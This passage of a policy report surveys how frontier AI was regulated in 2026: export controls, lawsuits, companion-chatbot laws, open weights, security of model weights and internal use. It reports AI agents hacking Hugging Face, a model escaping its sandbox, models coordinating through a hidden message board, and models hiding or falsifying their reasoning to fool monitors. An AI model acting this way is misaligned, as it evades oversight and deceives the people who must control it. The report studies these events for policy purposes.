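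The two sides then negotiated. Fortune (2026) reported that a June 26 letter let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but did not mention any change for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. On June 30 Commerce wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

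For those 18 days, the federal government made a public decision about a released model. In the June 2 order, it had disclaimed any authority to approve models under that order, but it could still use export controls. These are poorly suited to the task because they apply to foreigners. A developer able to verify nationality could have kept serving Americans, including American criminals. The department also did not publish a standard that the next developer could use to judge which jailbreaks justify a suspension.

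Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the flaw look small. Even by its account, the government's speed is defensible, because waiting for a hearing could have been disastrous if the jailbreak had unlocked the model's full hacking ability. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

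### The framework completed in August

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the administration had completed the voluntary framework and would discuss it with companies the next day. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the official gave no details of the framework's contents.

Anthropic had already promised, on June 30, to give government testers expanded access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. It also offered staff and computing power for the tests. Unlike the June order, these promises are not limited to cyber abilities. But Anthropic made them while it was getting its models back, and it did not give the government a right to refuse a release.

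The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the order's mechanisms could become de facto expectations for companies. That seems plausible after the events of June. A developer that declines to share a model breaks no rule, but it knows Commerce can act against the model after launch. This pressure may work even though the White House said, in a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, that it was not conducting AI model oversight.

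### Anthropic's pause in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

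In June, Anthropic had handled the same problem by broadening its filters. Its November decision suggests that it no longer expects broad filters to be enough for the next models. The pause applies only to general release, so Anthropic can still give a new model to selected partners, as it did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic will also judge for itself when the filters are good enough, and may end the pause earlier if its view changes.

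Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on news of the pause, at a time of mounting criticism from the AI safety community. A single day's trading is weak evidence about whether caution hurts a company's business, because any loss of customers to a rival with a newer model would show up later.

### What courts can do after a release

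Even when a developer releases a model lawfully, it may have to pay for harm the model causes. The injured person or their family usually has to prove that a defect in the product or the company's carelessness caused the injury. Under strict liability, the plaintiff has to prove a defect but not carelessness. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the company's test results and internal warnings become evidence.

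Several such cases concern ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for defective design and failure to warn, among other claims (MLex, *California litigation over chatbot safety*). In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

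Companies can dispute whether a chatbot's words are a product. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that the company's app was a product for claims about its design. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide who was responsible for the death.

The prospect of such suits may make a developer more careful before release, but the incentive weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $100 million. Insurance might narrow the gap if insurers demanded better safeguards, but no American law requires frontier developers to carry it. After a deliberately caused pandemic,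 it could also be impossible to prove which model had helped the attacker.

### A lawsuit to stop development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

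Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, then describes other cases in which models acted without human control, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also rely on executives' warnings that AI could cause catastrophic harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

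California's Unfair Competition Law suits this purpose because it lets a court order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. But private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice. Judges may also decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and defendants could argue that an order halting an industry's main work would do so. A narrower order, for example against one kind of experiment, would be easier to justify.

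As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Unless a judge orders otherwise, the suit does not stop the companies from releasing new models.

### Rules for chatbots that keep people company

Legislators have been much more specific about how some chatbots must treat their users. New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 5, 2025, and California's SB 243 since January 1, 2026. Both cover chatbots that can sustain a personal relationship with a user over many conversations. California excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. General chatbots such as ChatGPT may fall under California's definition, since many people use them for company.

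| | California, SB 243 | New York, AI companion law |
|---|---|---|
| User mentions suicide or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service, under a protocol that also prevents the chatbot from producing such content | Make reasonable efforts to detect this, and refer the user to a crisis service |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | At the start, though not more than once a day, and every three hours in a continuing conversation |
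| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images and sexual suggestions to known minors | No rule |
| Publication | Publish the suicide protocol; from July 1, 2027, report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | No rule |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

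Both laws regulate release in the sense that they make the suicide protocol a condition of offering the chatbot at all. The company still writes the protocol and chooses how to detect a user in danger, but it cannot leave out the referral to a crisis line. Someone outside the company can check for the referral by sending the chatbot a message and reading the reply. The California reports will also give the number of referrals each year, though a high number could mean good detection, many distressed users or too many false alarms.

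### Why legislators fixed these choices and left release open

Companion chatbots had identifiable victims. Garcia sued in October 2024, before either legislature acted, and the Raine family sued in August 2025, weeks before California passed SB 243. There were no known deaths from a biological weapon that a frontier model had helped to make. This difference explains why legislators took up companion chatbots, but it explains less about the kind of rule they wrote, because a legislature can require safeguards against a disaster that has not happened, as aviation and nuclear regulators do.

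Cost probably matters more. A crisis referral is cheap and doesn't delay a product, while a ban on releasing a dangerous model could cost a developer months of revenue from its best product. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed another bill to protect children, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Newsom feared that it could amount to a total ban for minors. Both bills concerned the same potential victims, but AB 1064 could have kept a product off the market. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Two vetoes by one governor don't establish a general rule, but they fit this explanation better than the idea that politicians care only about harms that have already occurred.

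Another reason is that legislators know what a person who mentions suicide should see, because crisis lines existed long before chatbots, but have no comparable agreement on how much laboratory help makes a model too dangerous to release. Showing someone a crisis line by mistake also does little harm, whereas a filter that wrongly blocks a request can stop a scientist's work. Anthropic's trouble with biology requests suggests that a law requiring a particular filter could force developers to keep using a crude one.

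A statute could forbid a large developer to offer a model that has crossed the developer's own biological weapons threshold unless the developer maintains a filter on requests related to biological weapons, tests it and publishes its error rates. The statute could leave the filter's design to the developer, as SB 243 leaves the details of the suicide protocol to the operator. Anthropic already runs such filters, so the cost to it would be small. None of the three state laws on frontier models contains this requirement.

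## Publishing the model weights or keeping them secure

Anthropic runs Fable 5's filters on computers it controls, so it can read a suspicious request, close an account or disable the model for everyone, as it did in June. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all these powers. If somebody steals the weights, the developer loses them over the thief's copy.

### What the developer gives up

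Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately. The developer doesn't see their requests, so it can't notice misuse or count how often people attempt it. If testers find a dangerous ability after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but the old one still works on every machine that has it.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection either, because more training can undo it. OpenAI tried this on its own open model, gpt-oss, before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable.

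Very large models are a partial exception. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, noted in a report on open weights that users of large models are more likely to rely on commercial data centers, which makes legal demands to take a model down more effective (NTIA, 2024). A model with 2 trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at one byte per weight, far too much for a laptop's memory. But a takedown demand would not stop a foreign government or a criminal group with its own servers.

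### What other people gain

Publishing the weights also has large benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and never send patient records to the developer. The developer can't see how the model is used, which keeps the records private but also prevents it from monitoring misuse. Small companies can adapt the model without training one from scratch, and hosting companies can compete to offer it cheaply. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, retrain it and publish what they find without asking for access or signing a non-disclosure agreement.

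Open weights also make users less dependent on a few suppliers. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers abroad lost access to both at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Japan had suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defenses, but the US government could have sent OpenAI the same kind of order. Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded copy, though users still depend on the developer to publish the next version. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Stanford HAI, a university research institute, expects their spread to change which countries' technology the world relies on.

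### How OpenAI tried to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI published two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Developers had commonly tested open models by checking how often they refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that attackers can retrain. Wallace and colleagues instead retrained the larger gpt-oss model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

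OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. For biology, they removed the model's refusals, trained it to search the web and gave it questions on laboratory work. For some of these questions, another OpenAI model, o3, inserted errors into real procedures for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

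They compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold, and with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web search. It was generally the most capable of the open models in biology, though worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

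The hacking training achieved little. The trained model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete any of the attacks on simulated computer networks without hints. The trained model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

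This was a much better test than counting refusals, because it examined the model an attacker could build. It also erred towards caution. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss would add.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. o3 had outperformed most expert virologists on one test, so a model close to it in biology can still worry people. OpenAI could also monitor o3's users, which it can't do with gpt-oss. The study measured what one team could do with 2025 methods, but the weights will remain available to people with better methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better software around the model, or further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might raise its scores.

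Comparing a release with existing open models also lets the danger grow in small steps. OpenAI's later framework partly avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline of 2021. Wallace and colleagues warn of the problem and advise developers to consider the total risk as well.

### Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta

The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack computer systems. It did not take full control in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, while the best comparison models did so in about 20 on average.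 Moonshot then published the weights.

Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish Kimi K3's weights. Three days after launch, demand for the model had used up the company's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. With public weights, other companies can serve the customers Moonshot can't, so the model still spreads.

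Another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights two weeks later. Z.ai said the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected late in training. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in a test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. The American institute's broader set of tests put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models.

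Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April because of this kind of ability. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that did nearly as well on one of the relevant tests. The restriction therefore gave defenders a head start of less than five months, which is useful if they fix their software in that time. How long a dangerous ability stays restricted depends largely on the most permissive developer that can build a model with it.

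Meta once published the weights of all its leading models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "the path forward" for AI in July 2024, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta now decides model by model whether to publish the weights. It did not publish those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, although it hoped to open later versions.

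### What the federal government did about weights

President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. In a 2024 report, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that there was "not sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" to justify restricting the models then available. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some future models.

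The NTIA report also identified the main problem with waiting, which is that evidence justifying a restriction might arrive only after developers had released models with the dangerous abilities. This is often tolerable for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw it, but for an open model the evidence would come too late to be of much use. The best closed models usually reach a given ability some months before open ones do, so they can serve as a warning. Mythos Preview served as such a warning in April 2026, but neither Congress nor any state passed a rule on open weights before Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

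In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that would have required companies to get a license to export the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models to most countries. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and did not control open weights, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

Open models also limited the rule's effect on closed ones. The rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *The Parting Blow*. If the largest open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a license. If another developer had then published a model trained with 5 × 10^26, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would have become exempt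 too.

A developer would have needed a license to send its model weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone in the world to download. Exempting published weights makes sense if the aim is to preserve an American lead, because a license can't protect a technology that rivals can already download. The exemption makes less sense if the aim is to prevent misuse, because publishing the weights also makes them available to people who might misuse them.

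The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before its main requirements would have taken effect. Commerce used other powers to impose controls on Anthropic in June 2026, and those controls also applied to closed models. American export rules generally exempt published technology, so the department would have had much less power over Fable 5 if Anthropic had published the model's weights.

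### Open models under the state laws

Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for use, modification or copying. Publishing the weights therefore counts as deployment and brings the usual duties at release, as it does under the New York and Illinois laws. None of the three laws exempts open models or adds duties specific to them.

A developer can therefore publish a dangerous model and still comply fully with these laws. Suppose Alder, the invented large developer, has not promised in its framework to withhold the weights of models with a certain biological ability. It may publish the weights of such a model if it follows its framework and describes the risk honestly. A group that downloads the model and removes its safeguards probably has no duties under these laws.

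SB 1047 would have changed this by banning the release of models, including open ones, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to consider what others could do with the weights after retraining the model, which was one reason Lofgren and Eshoo feared they would stop publishing weights. The fear was reasonable, since the bill would have made developers consider dangers they could no longer control, but those dangers exist even without such a law.

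### China's draft export controls

Beijing began to reconsider its own policy in the summer of 2026. RANE (2026) reported on July 7 that officials had met Chinese companies to discuss export restrictions or licenses for advanced models, possibly including open ones. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes a conflict between China's wish to spread its models widely and its worry about their growing hacking ability.

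On October 16 two Chinese ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. A large model would be restricted, meaning that its developer would need a license to export it, if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. Stan (2026) explains in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the draft would also restrict models trained on data the state considers important and ban the export of models trained on "core data".

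Technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) notes that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights, but only ERNIE 5.0 is closed and so can't use the exemption. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and would be restricted only because of its place in the top ten, but it is also exempt because its weights are public.

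It is less clear how the rules will treat a model that its developer has not yet published, because the exemption covers technology that is "already" public. A developer who qualifies for a simplified license would still have to get one. Exporters of the listed technologies have also had to register since October 16, while the ministries prepare the final list. Stan reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". This suggests that Chinese developers may need official clearance before a first open release. If the final rules require it, Chinese officials will have a say in a decision that American law leaves to developers.

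The draft comes from ministries, and as of early December 2026, no legislature had banned open-weight releases of frontier models or required a license for them. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models, except the most powerful ones, from some of its duties, and it does not require a license to publish weights.

### What a theft would do to the other safeguards

A developer that keeps its weights private has to protect them from theft. A thief can run the model without its filters and retrain it to answer anything. RAND, an American research institute, writes that stolen weights would give an attacker "the nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The developer would be unable to control who uses the stolen copy or shut it down.

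Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company reserves for vetted partners. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

A theft of the weights could be worse for the public in some ways than an open release, because hospitals, researchers and defenders would gain nothing from it and the developer might not know that anyone else had the model. State laws require developers to report such thefts in fewer cases than one might expect.

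### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, is the standard work on protecting weights from theft. It identifies 38 distinct ways to steal them, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped write the report. The methods include exploiting software flaws, bribing employees and breaking into a building. The report also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably withstand.

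| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
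| 5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The right security level depends on who would want the model. Level 3 might be enough for a model that interests only fraudsters. A model that can find flaws in every major operating system would attract intelligence agencies, which calls for level 4 or 5. There is no settled way to reach level 5. The first draft of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026 and is meant to provide that degree of protection while still letting researchers do their work.

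Securing the weights is difficult largely because it conflicts with daily work. Researchers want quick access to the weights for experiments, and every person or machine with access is another target. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that developers will probably move them entirely into data centers.

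One useful defense against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the same theft takes about six months, which gives security staff far more time to notice it. Anthropic described a control of this kind when it tightened its security in May 2025.

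### What developers say they have reached

The leading developers do not publish a rating on RAND's scale, so the speaker in the FAR.AI talk gave a personal estimate. Anthropic came closest when it announced in May 2025 that its new measures should protect its weights against most attackers, including criminal groups. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from this claim. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so Anthropic's stated standard fell short of that level in one respect, whatever its actual defenses were. Anthropic had narrowed its policy to exclude such insiders only days before announcing that it met the standard.

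Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends RAND's security level 2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Outsiders can't easily test whether the company has met these targets. Developers have a good reason to keep the details secret, because a full account of their defenses would help someone trying to steal the weights. But they could publish an independent assessor's overall rating without revealing how the defenses work.

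### The state laws set no minimum

All three state laws require a large developer to describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff, but they don't specify how secure the weights must be. Alder could write that it stores its weights on an ordinary company server and that employees need a password. As long as Alder does what it describes, it meets this requirement, even if a competent hacker could steal the weights in a week. The Illinois audit will test only whether the description is accurate.

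SB 1047 would have required reasonable protection against theft before training began. The withdrawn federal export rule also set security conditions for advanced models stored in some foreign countries. Neither applies today, so developers only have to disclose how they guard their weights.

Developers have a strong motive to secure their weights, since a rival that stole them could sell the same product. But that motive reflects only their own losses. A company might reasonably refuse to spend $500 million to protect a model that earns it $300 million, even if a theft could cause billions of dollars in damage to other people. A legal minimum for security would be most useful in that situation. The law could specify what kind of attacker a developer must protect a model against once it reaches a given capability threshold, and leave the methods to the developer and its auditor.

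## Training and using models inside the company

Good security keeps outsiders away from a model, but the developer's own staff and the AI agents they run can still use it. American law barely regulates three decisions the developer makes long before a customer sees the model: whether to start training it, when to let staff and agents work with it, and how much AI research to hand over to it.

### Why most rules start at release

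Product law mainly protects the people who buy or use a product, so most of its duties begin when a company puts the product on the market. Regulators can also notice a release easily because it happens in public on a known date. Internal use can begin gradually, with a few researchers one week and hundreds of agents a month later, and nobody outside the company sees it start.

The three state laws cover a company from the start of training, but a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. If Alder, the invented large developer, finishes a model in January, uses it for research all year and never makes it available to others, it never has to publish a report on that model. Such cases may become common, and if companies keep their strongest models internal, the public would know least about those models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and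 OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

No American statute in force restricts the decision to begin a training run. SB 1047 would have required developers to secure a model, prepare a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol before training it. Without such a law, a developer may start training a larger model while its staff are still working out why the last one misbehaved.

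The state laws regulate internal use a little more. A large developer's framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The developer still chooses who gets access and when. It has even more freedom over how much research to automate, because automated research is not one of the harms in the definition of catastrophic risk. The laws cover such research only if it creates a foreseeable risk of a listed harm, such as a model evading its developer's control.

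A federal agency has restricted internal use at least once. The Commerce Department's export order of June 2026 barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI models help build better AI models, which then help build even better ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes it as a matter of degree in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). At one end, companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervening or understanding how. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Anthropic had warned in June that it could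 happen within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

The process can speed itself up. Suppose one generation of models takes six months to develop, and each new generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as before. The next three generations would take 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months, so all four would arrive in about 14 and a half months instead of 24. A shortage of computing power could break this pattern, and nobody knows how long the pattern would last.

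Some acceleration has already happened. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer from these figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human team working without AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The inputs are rough, so the date could easily be wrong by years.

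A developer that lets a model do AI research is also deciding how long people will have to check each new model. If a thorough check takes three months and a new generation arrives every two, staff will still be testing each model when its successor replaces it. A hidden flaw can also carry over to the next model if the flawed model writes its successor's training code and the tests meant to catch the flaw.

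### Dangers that need no customer

An ordinary customer types a request and reads the answer, but an agent inside the company may be able to change training code, start experiments on the company's computers and open the files that hold the weights. If it misbehaves, it could copy the weights to an outside server, alter the data for the next model or switch off a monitor. Staff may also run it without the filters built for the public, because those filters block work that staff need to do.

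Developers do not always notice what their models are doing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and detected this only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Models that can leave messages for one another might coordinate or pass on tricks, and testing one model on its own could miss that.

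Staff have often caught bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources blame this on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for passing tests, because a capable model can learn to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. If they are right, this monitoring works worst on the most advanced internal models, which only the developer can examine.

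After a release, thousands of users and researchers can report strange behavior. The Midas Project could dispute OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published a safety report on it. Watchdogs can't dispute a company's handling of a model they don't know exists.

Apollo Research's 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two main ways internal use could end badly. A company might automate its research with a model that pursues its own aims, and lose control of it. Or a company might use its unreleased models to gain so much power, out of public view, that nobody could hold it to account. Events in 2026 support the first worry better than the second. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's August risk report raised the company's rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models. No public evidence shows a developer secretly gaining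 this kind of power, though such evidence would be hard to find.

Internal use also makes models safer in some ways. Staff discover many faults only by working with a model, and a company can switch off an internal model without cutting off customers. These are good reasons to test a new model in a closed environment, but weaker reasons to give it access to the company's code. Apollo advised Anthropic not to use an early version of Claude Opus 4 even internally, and Anthropic had no legal duty to take that advice.

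### What developers must send to the states

SB 53 imposes one recurring duty specifically about internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The developer may specify another reasonable schedule.

The public doesn't see these summaries. SB 53 requires the office to accept them confidentially and to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and it exempts the summaries from California's public records law.

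The developer also has wide discretion over what to write. The office receives a summary rather than the assessment itself, and SB 53 does not say what the summary must contain. Alder could write that it had considered whether its models might evade control and judged the risk to be low. It would not have to name the models, give test results, say how many agents are at work or estimate how much of its research they do. If Alder had made no assessment that quarter, it would have nothing to summarize, although it might then have broken its own framework.

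Developers can report much more than this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. None of the three states requires these figures.

The summaries can also arrive late. If Alder gives a new model access to its code on January 5 and reports on March 31, the model will have had access for twelve weeks before the state learns about the risk. SB 53 gives the office no power to make Alder stop using the model. Alder would risk a penalty for lying in the summary, but not for continuing to use a model it had honestly described as dangerous, unless its own framework forbade that.

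New York and Illinois will also require summaries from January 1, 2027. New York's new oversight office could make them more useful by requiring more detail. Illinois developers will report each quarter to the state's emergency management agency. According to Latham & Watkins, they need the agency's agreement to use another schedule, whereas California developers can set their own. From 2028, the Illinois auditor should also be able to read the assessments behind the summaries and report when a summary leaves out an important finding.

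Lawmakers could still go further. A California proposal to let the state cap self-improvement is pending, as is the federal legislation that Amodei outlined in November.

### Delays and waiting periods in 2026

Developers have adopted stricter limits than the law requires. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI on August 18, cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. That threshold calls for safeguards during development. OpenAI said it planned to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' reasoning and expand research on making models pursue the aims their developers intend, known as alignment.

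On the same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, so there may have been two pauses.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers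 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to matter much less. Lifland says dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later in the group's model, and considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic is continuing its other research, and staff can spend the six weeks finding better ways to train models. But Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve its security and alignment work, and the forecast does not measure whether that work improved.

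Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research appears to be allowed during the wait. Anthropic decides which models and which research the rule covers, and it may end the experiment at any time.

Waiting two weeks to use a new model delays research by less than two weeks, because researchers keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made them 5% faster, they lose about 0.7 days of work (14 × 0.05). The loss grows if the company waits after every improvement and research speeds up sharply. Assuming both, Lifland estimates that 14-day waits would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

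Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that 14-day waits would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Because the two estimates come from the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Both are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Even 60-day waits, the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require, would add only 126 days by Gould and Bostock's estimate.

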